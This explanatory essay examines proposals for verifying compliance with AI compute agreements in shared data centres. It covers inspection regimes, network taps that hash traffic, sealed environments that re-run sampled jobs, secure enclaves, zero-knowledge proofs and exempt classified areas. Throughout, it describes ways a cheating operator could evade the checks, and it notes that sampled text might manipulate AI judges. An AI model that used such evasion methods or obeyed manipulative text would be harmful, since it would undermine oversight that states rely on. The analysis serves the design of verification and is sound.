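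Until better technology exists, inspectors could check the code of a permitted job while it ran and record its power use and network traffic. Later they would need only these readings, and would ask to see the code again if the readings changed. To reduce the risk of leaks, the inspectors might live at the site for a time with limited contact with their home country.

This could work well for a company that runs a few chatbots on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart expect a small number of models to account for much of the world's AI computing. In a data centre that rents chips to many customers, however, inspectors would be reading code almost constantly. The design also avoids a technical problem by creating a political one, because it requires the kind of access that governments have historically been least willing to give. It is an improvement only if leaders fear AI enough to accept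 that access.

Another method from Scher and Thiergart needs no access to code. The operator would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A chatbot can run within one group, but training a very large model usually involves constant exchanges among thousands of chips. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment, then leave cameras to watch them. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible in under a year, but warn that better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it. The method would also interfere with large scientific simulations, many of which need fast connections because their chips also exchange data constantly.

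The proposed regimes mainly apply the same tools to non-AI work as to AI work: inspectors could re-run it, read its code or study its readings. Mixed buildings are harder to check, according to the proposals, because comparing expected and actual power use is less reliable when AI and other chips share a supply. Some large data centres with no AI chips might also have to register, because their owners could convert them to AI use. A threshold of one megawatt, enough to power roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

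For classified work, they recommend that governments keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. This is sensible for new data centres, though the US Army is already inviting companies to build on its bases. It is too late for existing supercomputers such as El Capitan and Venado.

### Inspections that no government has to demand

By July 2025, no government had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments are especially reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally. In June 2026, these researchers proposed a regime in which an unusual reading could automatically trigger an inspection.

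The proposed regime has three layers, all of which a new international organisation would run. The first is a global monitoring network, which would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any readings that operators volunteer. The second is on-site inspection, which would be routine at the most important facilities and could also follow an anomaly or a government's request. The third is an automatic trigger.

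The trigger would make inspections less insulting to the host, which could treat a visit as the result of a formula. Governments would still argue about the formula, but they could do so before they knew whose data centre it would flag first.

Its weakness is false alarms. A network that checked 500 sites every day and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would trigger about 1,800 unnecessary inspections a year, compared with the 200 industry inspections the OPCW made in 2025. Monthly checks with the same error rate would reduce this to 60, but could miss a training run that lasted less than a month. Shared data centres would probably be wrongly flagged most often, since their electricity use is the hardest to interpret.

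Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't explain how the regime would treat non-AI or classified work. Without an exemption, an unusually large simulation at a nuclear weapons laboratory could automatically bring in foreign inspectors. Governments with such laboratories would surely ask for an exemption before signing.

### The designs side by side

| | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
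|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who inspects** | National or international inspectors | A government or third party; choice left open | Mainly international inspectors | A new international organisation |
| **What they see** | Chips, activity logs and training records | Mostly test results, plus what employees tell them | Chips, camera footage and readings; sometimes code | Remote data first; access during visits not specified |
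| **Which facilities** | Data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Any group of thousands of AI chips under one owner's control, even across sites | Sites with AI chips, perhaps with only hundreds | The most important sites routinely, others after an anomaly |
| **Non-AI work** | Silent | Host must account for it on AI chips | Same checks as for AI; some non-AI sites may have to register | Silent |
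| **Classified work** | Silent | Advice on storing secret data; no procedure for secret sites | Advice to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites | Silent |

The two designs that deal with non-AI work both require its owners to disclose more. This is hard to avoid, because if inspectors accepted the label "simulation" without checking, any cheat could easily pass off AI work as simulation.

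### Where the four users would object

Scher and Thiergart's regime is the easiest to apply to the imaginary facility, because it relies on visits more than the other regimes do. Each of the four users would probably object at a different stage.

The ministry with the classified block would object first, when the operator registered the chips, because even their number may be secret.

Customers who rent the chips could probably accept registration, counting and cameras, because the operator owns the chips and a camera pointed at a rack doesn't show whose job is running. They would object if the operator had to log their jobs for inspectors, since many chose a cloud company that promised not to monitor them that way.

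Universities would worry less about the logs, because they publish much of their work anyway. But they would object if inspectors proposed slow connections between groups of chips. The 3,000 accelerators in the simulation block would be split into 24 groups, and a storm simulation designed to use the whole block might run too slowly to be useful.

The AI developer trains models openly, so it wouldn't have to accept the slow connections. It might welcome a count that also applied to its competitors. It would object if inspectors asked to read its code, and might offer to have its training re-run in a trusted data centre instead. If no such data centre existed yet, the inspectors would have to choose between reading the code and taking the developer's word.

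### Finding inspectors and paying them

An inspection regime needs far more inspectors if they are stationed at sites than if they visit. Among regimes that rely on visits, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock requires about five staff, so a permanent presence at 500 data centres would take about 2,500.

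Those salaries would total $325 million a year at $130,000 each, the top of the current range at the IAEA and the OPCW, or $1.25 billion at $500,000 each, the low end of what a senior engineer may earn in advanced AI. Paying 100 inspectors the higher salary would cost $50 million a year, while the 20,000 accelerators in one medium-sized facility would cost $600 million at $30,000 each. For a small inspectorate, money would be less of an obstacle than persuading an international organisation to pay some staff several times as much as others. Only some inspectors would need to be AI specialists, because technicians could count chips and check seals.

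It is harder to control what inspectors do after they leave. Someone who has read an AI company's training code would be valuable to its competitors, and a seven-year limit on employment like the OPCW's would force inspectors to find other jobs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, if AI advances quickly, the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years. A two-year ban on working for AI developers would fit that estimate, but few specialists would accept it without pay. If 14 people left an inspectorate of 100 each year, about 28 would be under the ban at any time, and paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost about $14 million annually. This looks affordable, though no payment would stop an inspector who was already working for an intelligence service.

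Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI systems as inspectors, partly because their memory could be erased after a visit. They wrote in mid-2025 that it was unclear when such systems would be capable and reliable enough. AI has become much better at long technical tasks since then, so trust may now be the larger difficulty. The host would worry that the system was leaking secrets, and the verifier that the host had tampered with it.

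### A rival, an international body or a domestic agency

A rival state has the strongest motive to find a violation and can combine an inspection with information from its own intelligence services, but it is also the inspector the host has most reason to fear. Baker and colleagues think a third party would win the host's trust more easily, but might take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

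The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries without leading AI companies should play a large part in inspections, because a country with such companies might go easy on them or use inspections to learn its rivals' methods. It proposes Australia, which has no leading AI developer and already hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors nuclear tests, but acknowledges that Beijing would not see a United States ally as fully neutral. A country with no advanced AI industry may also have few people who can recognise a disguised training run, so it would have to train inspectors or hire them from the countries it was meant to be independent of. The article's more modest suggestion, that Australia support voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in new data centres, would help with this shortage.

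A domestic agency would have easier access to a shared building, but under a treaty between rivals it would answer to the government whose compliance it was checking. It could still do the routine inspections and report its findings to an international body, which would reinspect a random sample of sites. This arrangement would reduce the number of foreigners who enter the building, but it would add little assurance about the classified block if only the domestic agency could go inside.

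### Calls for international oversight

On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN Security Council had discussed AI and international security on 23 September, with a briefing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

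"Independent oversight" could mean anything from a panel of scientists to inspectors inside data centres. Krawec rates confidential hardware inventories as hard to introduce mainly because no central authority exists to receive them, and even a modest body could fill that role. If governments met the deadline and chose inspections, Scher and Thiergart's estimates suggest that registers, chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes could be in place soon afterwards. A trusted data centre for re-running jobs might not be ready until the 2030s.

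## Can compliance be checked without showing the inspector the work?

An inspector could check AI work without seeing it if machines that both sides accept re-ran a random sample of jobs and reported only whether they followed the rule. This would suit a data centre that mostly runs chatbots, but it would suit one shared with non-AI work much less, because many non-AI jobs are hard to repeat and somebody would have to record them.

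Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes such a system in the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). The design assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are hostile states, each helped by all its companies. The equipment would attach to existing AI machines, so governments could install it in weeks or months without waiting for new chips.

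### Recording traffic without reading it

The system relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Installers would put one on every link between a group of accelerators and the outside world. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the tap copies the question on its way in and the answer on its way out. It also copies everything else on the cable, such as staff logins, downloads and other tenants' traffic, without separating one kind from another.

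It divides the stream into chunks and calculates a hash of each one, which is a short string of digits. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. Only the hashes go to the verifier, while the operator stores the data on its own disks with a list of what each stretch of traffic was. Each hash commits the operator to the original data, because if the verifier later asks about a chunk, an altered version would not match the hash.

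The hashes don't show what the traffic contains, though their number would probably show how busy the site is unless the operator padded the traffic.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a tap at the edge of a cluster makes it hard to get a hidden job's results out unnoticed. The tap cannot stop the job from running, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who secretly trains a large model and wants to use it elsewhere. It is a weaker obstacle if the result is a short message.

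### Re-running the sample

The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed group of computers inside the operator's data centre. The operator then supplies the matching data, along with the model and settings needed to repeat the job.

The sealed environment contains at least three small clusters, including one for the host to rely on, one for the verifier and one for a third party. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the job again, compares the answer with the recorded one, and checks that the job followed the rule, for instance that its model is on an approved list. If the clusters agree, the environment releases a short result to both sides. For a clean sample, this could be just the list of hashes checked.

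Re-running a large model takes fast, complicated chips, which a government may not fully trust even if it bought them itself. Cankaya suggests having a small, simple computer give the job to the fast chip without revealing the operator's claimed answer. A tampered chip cannot copy an answer it hasn't seen, so it has to do the calculation.

An operator that cannot produce the data, or produces data that don't match the hash, fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or something may have broken, so the two sides investigate. If the clusters disagree, no result comes out, and the two sides also investigate.

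The short verdict is like the red or green light on an information barrier used to inspect nuclear warheads, except that the operator still has the data and can repeat a disputed check. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to avoid detection by future software as well as current software.

### What each side has to trust

Neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied, which matters because it is extremely difficult to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

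Both sides have to trust some much simpler parts, mainly optical splitters. The simplest kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so light entering one comes out of both. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope or take one to a laboratory.

Splitters let each side check the other's equipment. The verifier relies on the tap, but the operator may fear that it sends out secrets along with the hashes. A splitter therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, which the operator checks by recalculating the hashes from its own data. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so a device belonging to the operator receives the hashes and resends them as new light pulses. The verifier may then fear that this device alters the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's equipment, which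 compares it with the original.

Random numbers need similar care, because ordinary network messages contain some and whoever chooses them could use them to hide information. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two into a number that neither side can control.

These precautions are useless if data can leave by another route. Guards or cameras have to monitor who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors have to detect unusual radio and sound signals. Cankaya thinks blocking every hidden signal is unrealistic, but that limiting the leak rate to less than about a kilobit a second is much more achievable. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

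The sealed environment needs stricter protection because it puts the verifier's computers next to the host's models and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might fill only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than the rest of the building.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction *p* of the records are violations and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 0.1 per cent of records are violations, checking 5,000 gives a chance of 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99.3 per cent.

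| Share of records that are violations | 500 samples | 5,000 samples | 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs about as many samples as a medium-sized one for the same assurance about the fraction of records that are violations. Deterrence may take far fewer than 5,000 samples. In the hypothetical bargain between two states, a 40 per cent chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. If 0.1 per cent of records were violations, 511 samples would give that chance.

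The calculation holds only if the taps capture all traffic, because sampling cannot detect a forbidden job whose traffic leaves by an untapped cable.

It also assumes that the sealed environment will recognise a violation when it examines one. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of catching one with 5,000 samples would fall from 99.3 to about 92 per cent. If it recognised a tenth, the chance would be 39 per cent. The environment should reliably recognise violations of a rule that permits only listed models, but a ban on using AI for fraud is much harder to check. Cankaya expects AI systems inside the sealed environment to judge such cases, but they would make mistakes, and text in the sampled records might manipulate them.

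A small share of the records can represent a large share of the computing. Suppose the AI developer's 10,000 accelerators in the imaginary facility each produce 2,000 word fragments a second, and each fragment is sent out as about 200 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues use these figures for a fully occupied cluster. The accelerators would send out about 346 terabytes a day. A secretly trained one-terabyte model would make up 0.3 per cent of the traffic on the day it left, and 5,000 samples from that day would almost certainly include a piece of it. Over 90 days, however, the model would be only 0.003 per cent of the traffic, and 5,000 samples from the whole period would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore take 5,000 samples every day.

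### Chips with protected execution areas

The secure enclaves that cloud companies already sell could replace some of this equipment. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how an inspector could use them. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program that started inside the enclave. An inspector who has already reviewed that program can then identify it remotely. The program might, for example, block unapproved models and record how much computing it does.

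Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services in roughly this way, so companies have a commercial reason to keep improving the technology. That is an advantage over equipment that only a treaty would require.

Enclaves are less convincing between hostile states. The host can physically attack the chips in its own building, and Nvidia did not design the enclaves in its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controls the keys that certify its chips could sign a false report without a chip. China would have to rely on American companies to refuse if their own government asked for false reports.

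The signed hash can also leave out settings that change what a program does. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's system.

A more basic gap is that an enclave's report covers only the enclave itself, not a second program running beside it on the same machine. Gloria Z gives the example of an operator who hides 1 per cent of the computing in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. If each GPU performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the hidden share would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in roughly 100 days. An inspector would still need compute accounting to rule out such hidden computing.

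### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, while revealing nothing else about its secret inputs. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a recorded answer, without showing anyone the answer or the model's weights. Cankaya would prefer such proofs to the sealed environment if they required little enough computation, because the verifier's computers would never handle the operator's data.

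These proofs still take a lot of computation. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed a GPU can make about 108 proofs a day, so proving 5,000 samples a day would occupy about 47 GPUs. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. The same number of samples would then need about 470 GPUs, or nearly 5 per cent of the AI developer's block. The estimate extrapolates from a trend in much smaller models, so the true figure could be quite different.

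Current proof systems also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the proof systems can't easily reproduce a recorded answer exactly. Most proof systems require the model's architecture to be public, and many developers keep that secret.

Taps would still be necessary, since a proof that one job ran as declared doesn't show that no other job ran. A shared building would also need a new proof system for each important kind of simulation, and the existing tools for AI would probably not help much.

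### The neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose checking compliance at a separate data centre that the two sides would jointly build and guard, presumably in a neutral country. Neither side could read the data there. The operator's machines would produce commitments through enclaves, taps or both, and the operator would later send the matching data, encrypted, to the neutral site. Programs there would test the data, tell both sides the results and delete everything else. Both sides would examine the equipment, but the verifier could keep its test questions secret so that the host couldn't prepare for them.

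In the MIRI design, confidential data never leave the operator's site, even encrypted. This requires a sealed environment in every monitored data centre, and each one is another place where secrets could leak. A country with 250 large data centres would need 250 sealed environments, whereas a design that used neutral sites might need only a few. Cankaya leaves open whether several data centres should share a sealed environment. A defence ministry would probably find it easier to accept a sealed room on its own premises than to send its data abroad.

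Harack and colleagues warn that their system cannot, on its own, verify AI that uses outside tools such as the internet. Data can enter and leave through the tool, and the verifier has no control over what happens at the other end. This gap was modest when chatbots mainly answered questions, but it is large now that many AI systems work as agents and spend much of their time online.

Their July 2025 report gives approximate judgements of which agreements states could verify.

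| Kind of agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

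Equipment outside the chip, such as taps, might take as little as several months of focused work to develop and install. New features inside chips would take several years. But Harack and colleagues also report that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand serious attacks by a state with strong hacking capabilities, and that fixing this will take years. The "yes" for data centres therefore depends on better computer security as well as the inspection equipment, and it assumes that governments want the system to work.

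### What happens to the other tenants

In their tap design, Cankaya and colleagues assume that the traffic comes from customers using AI models. The verifier can check this traffic by re-running the model on the same question, which should give the same answer. In principle, everything that leaves a monitored group of machines should follow from what went in. But Cankaya acknowledges that much of the traffic isn't AI work, even at an AI server, and asks experts how practical this requirement is.

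In a shared building, the sealed environment often couldn't repeat the recorded work. A bank's payment system produces results that depend on every account balance at that moment, so repeating one record might require a copy of the whole database from that time. Nobody can re-run a video call, because the people on it were the source of the data. A weather simulation is easier to repeat, since it usually starts from saved files. The sealed environment would have to accept the operator's label for any record it couldn't repeat, so an operator who was cheating would probably label forbidden traffic as a video call.

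The recording may trouble tenants more than the checks do. The operator has to keep a readable copy of the traffic, or be able to recreate it, for as long as the agreement requires. If a hospital rents a few servers, the operator holds months of its patient data because another tenant trains AI models. One theft from the archive could expose the data of every customer in the building.

Some organisations already record their networks on this scale. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture traffic for financial regulation. Until May 2026, when the US government replaced its logging standard, federal agencies at the standard's highest level had to keep 72 hours of traffic. But these organisations were recording their own networks, under rules that applied to them.

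Encryption makes recording less intrusive but also less useful. If a tenant holds its own keys, the operator can store only encrypted data, which can't be analysed in the sealed environment unless the tenant hands over the keys. Cankaya notes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the taps may also conflict with what strict security standards for AI companies require about encrypted traffic. Operators could store the keys next to the recordings, but the keys would then need as much protection as the data.

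The operator could tap only the AI machines, without monitoring the rental customers or the universities. For chatbots, each monitored group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators, so the AI developer's 10,000 might form 40 groups of 250. For training, a group may have to include the whole training cluster.

But half of the facility's accelerators would then be outside the system, and any of them could run the forbidden job. The taps can protect the hospital's privacy or help account for the chips it rents, but they can't do both fully.

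A memory check might close a little of this gap. The verifier fills a server's entire memory with random data, then demands random pieces of it back quickly. A server still holding a hidden model would not have room for all the data. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks. An operator could run it whenever a rental customer left, so that nobody could leave a half-trained model for the next tenant to continue. Running the check in the middle of a simulation that lasts weeks would be far too disruptive.

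### Can a computer repeat its own work exactly?

Exact repetition is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds up to 101. An AI chip does a vast number of additions, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling at once.

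A single unpredictable component can therefore prevent the match, and operators often update their software. A strict rule might force them to stop updating it or give up their fastest programs, which would burden honest work as much as cheating.

Cankaya replies that the differences are mostly predictable. If the operator avoids a few kinds of unpredictable operation and records how it divided the job, the type of chip, the software versions and the exact model, only the number of requests processed together still changes from moment to moment, and that is easy to log. He has reproduced in software the rounding of a model with four billion weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released programs that make a leading model's answers exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

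A looser test, called DiFR, avoids much of the difficulty of exact repetition by tolerating small differences. But an operator could use that tolerance to hide data in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. This risk makes exact repetition worth some extra effort.

This argument works well for chatbots. Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones, but inspectors could repeat short stretches from saved copies of the model, as Shavit proposed. None of the evidence concerns scientific software. A university's climate model may contain decades of code by many people, and making its results exactly repeatable could be a research project in itself.

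### What it would cost

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the imaginary facility's $600 million of accelerators, the two limits would be $60 million and $6 million.

Taps between the data centre and the outside world should be easy to afford. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts their upfront cost at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's own, or less than $60,000 for $600 million of hardware. Taps on the much faster links inside the building are more difficult, and would probably have to check a random sample of the traffic. Storage also looks affordable. Ninety days of the AI developer's traffic would take up about 31,000 terabytes, or a little under $1 million of disks at an assumed $30 per terabyte.

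These figures are less reliable for a shared building. The estimate for taps assumes total traffic is at most about 100 times what the chatbots alone would produce, and tenants who move video or large scientific files might push it higher.

Guards could easily cost more than the electronics. Staffing four posts around the clock would take about 20 people and cost $2 million a year, assuming $100,000 per person. That is 0.3 per cent of the value of the imaginary facility's chips. For a university with 300 accelerators worth $9 million, the same protection would cost 22 per cent of the chips' value every year. Cost is therefore a weak objection for large AI companies but a strong one for the many small sites that mix AI with other research.

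### Faults that look like cheating

A failed check doesn't show whether the operator lied or a part broke. Large clusters break often. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 GPUs, and at that rate the imaginary facility would have about ten a day. Most faults would not damage a record, but some would, and a failed disk can look the same as deliberately destroyed evidence.

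Even rare faults would make sampling considerably less reliable. Suppose 0.1 per cent of honest records fail the check for technical reasons. A sample of 5,000 records from an honest operator would then include about five failures. If another 0.1 per cent of records were violations, there would be about ten. A verifier that accused operators at ten or more failures would wrongly accuse an honest one 3 per cent of the time. It would catch the cheating operator only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent if honest records never failed.

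If the verifier increased the number of samples to 50,000 and made an accusation at 75 or more failures, it would catch the cheat over 99 per cent of the time and accuse an honest operator in fewer than one audit in 1,000. But this works only if the verifier knows the normal rate of faults, and a host that planned to cheat could raise that rate first by letting its machines become unreliable.

Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. He does not say what those investigations would involve, which he considers partly a political question.

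If the data survive, a faulty re-run seems straightforward to resolve. The two sides can run the job again on fresh machines, and the fault will probably disappear. Missing data are much harder to deal with, though the operator could protect itself by keeping two copies.

Deliberate faults are a risk to the host as well. If the verifier's cluster disagrees with the others, the disagreement can carry one bit of secret information out of the sealed environment. The host and the verifier would therefore have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating the cluster.

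### What engineers have built

No one has built the complete system yet. When Cankaya and colleagues published their tap design in April 2026, they had tested it in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and noted that other researchers had already built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic at full speed.

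Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, England, is working on the most relevant prototype. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR test on one rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* compares how well different processors calculate the hashes. Amodo has also begun experiments on wiping memory. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods too.

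The field is still tiny. In August, Perrigo (2026) called it "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the British government should collaborate on existing projects before starting its own, and acknowledges that his company has an interest in this.

Amodo's pilot should show whether taps and re-running work together on real hardware. But a single rack of AI chips is close to the easiest case, because the team can fill nearly all of it with AI work it chose itself. A trial that added a weather model and a few ordinary rental customers would be a much better test for shared data centres.

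## Can sensitive work be separated off and left uninspected?

A government can keep inspectors away from its secret work by putting that work on separate machines that the agreement exempts from inspection. This protects secrets well, but someone could break the rule unseen in the exempt area. How much that matters depends mainly on how much computing the area can do, and outsiders can partly limit that amount without going in.

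### Keeping AI apart from everything else

Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible. They argue that an inspector learns little from walking past a rack of accelerators but could learn a great deal from walking past advanced weapons or industrial equipment.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would make similar advice binding. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities and aim to keep other kinds of computer out of them. The precedent is START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty, which barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Separation would also prevent an emergency shutdown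 from affecting other tenants.

Separating off sensitive work suits a bank whose payment system runs on ordinary processors, because the servers can move next door, where inspectors don't need to check them. But the scientific simulations in the imaginary facility run on accelerators, and moving those 3,000 chips to a separate building would just create another site that could train AI. Projects that alternate between simulation and training, as on the Venado supercomputer, would also need a fast connection between the two buildings, which inspectors would have to monitor.

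### Where to draw the boundary

| Boundary | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The operator can reassign chips one at a time | Thousands of protective cases to fit and check |
| Rack or pod | Matches the size of many AI jobs | An inspector may have to attend repairs |
| Shipping container | The owner can hide its location | Broken chips stay idle or go back for checking |
| Hall | Both sides can share power and cooling | Spare chips cannot move to whoever needs them |
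| Building or site | Inspectors never come near the secret work | Separate power, cooling and staff |

A case around a single chip could contain a secure processor and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it, but the imaginary facility would need 20,000 of these cases. Harack and colleagues think a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, may be a more useful unit. Nvidia already sells a rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs. The researchers suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other hardware so that nobody can spy on it from the next rack.

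Repairs are a problem for pods, because a technician who replaces a chip could also tamper with the monitoring. The verifier would want an inspector present, and nobody knows how much this would slow the work. The imaginary facility is expected to have about ten interruptions a day. If half of them required someone to open a rack, an inspector would have to attend about five repairs a day.

Harack and colleagues propose standard shipping containers for armed forces that want to hide where their computers are. Both sides would check the hardware together and seal it in a container, which the owner could then take anywhere. The verifier would keep receiving signals from the container through a network that concealed its location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says about 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, so the classified block would need about 30 containers.

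Harack and colleagues call the container idea highly speculative. A rival might find a container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the container's sensors reacted. An owner who opened a container for repairs would have to take it back for another joint check, so the owner would probably buy spare chips and leave broken ones in place. If 5 per cent failed between checks, 150 of the 3,000 chips would be idle.

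Separate halls are much simpler, especially where the walls already exist, but they can waste capacity. Suppose the classified block is busy 70 per cent of the time. In a shared arrangement, the operator could rent out the idle time, worth about $16 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A fixed boundary would prevent this, because chips that moved in and out of the exempt area would be very hard to track. The operator of Lux would lose much of its freedom to redivide the machine as demand changes.

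Moving sensitive work to a separate site is the cleanest solution for a new data centre, but at an existing one the operator would have to pay for a second set of the facilities that sensitive and other work now share.

### How long a violation would take

Suppose the agreement exempts the 3,000 classified accelerators, and each can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about what an H100 manages with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they perform

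3,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

They would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about 97 days. The earlier estimate for this block was 19 days because the chips in Lux are five times as fast with eight-bit numbers.

Proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a limit above which training would be banned. The limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty, 10<sup>25</sup> in another proposal, and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two.

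| Exempt computing | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 older chips | 10 days | 97 days | 26 years |
| 3,000 newer chips | 2 days | 19 days | 5 years |
| Five linked areas, older chips | 2 days | 19 days | 5 years |
| Five linked areas, newer chips | 9 hours | 4 days | 13 months |

Other countries could reasonably tolerate one exempt area of this size if the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, but not if it were 10<sup>24</sup>, because a forbidden run would then be over before anyone had arranged a visit. The rows for linked areas assume that training across several sites wastes no time. This is optimistic from the cheat's point of view, though Harack and colleagues also plan for only small losses.

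The calculation also assumes that the ministry uses its chips for nothing else. If half of them were always running simulations, the older block would take 193 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. Inspectors who cannot look inside would have to plan for the shorter time.

An exempt area with a fixed number of chips would become more dangerous each year as training methods improve. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 3,000 chips would have to fall to 1,000 after one year and about 330 after two to give the same protection. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly to slow this trend.

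### Limiting an area without entering it

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement must be under some form of control. An area can be exempt from inspection under this principle if outsiders can establish that its capacity is too small for a violation.

Inspectors could count chips at the door of an exempt hall. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips someone owns doesn't require checking what the chips do. The draft treaty would have countries give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, let inspectors watch the move, and treat broken chips as working until someone certified their destruction. The same rules could apply to the hall. Inspectors could start doing this now, though Ansari notes that physical inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. A few smuggled chips would make little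 difference, since another 100 would shorten the 97 days by only three.

A door count needs a starting number, which the ministry may want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could commit to such facts digitally and reveal them later, when they were less sensitive. The number could be false, though, and nobody might find out until then. The limit should also be in operations per second rather than chips. Otherwise the ministry could replace its old accelerators with ones like those in Lux and cut the time needed to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations from 97 days to 19 without changing the count.

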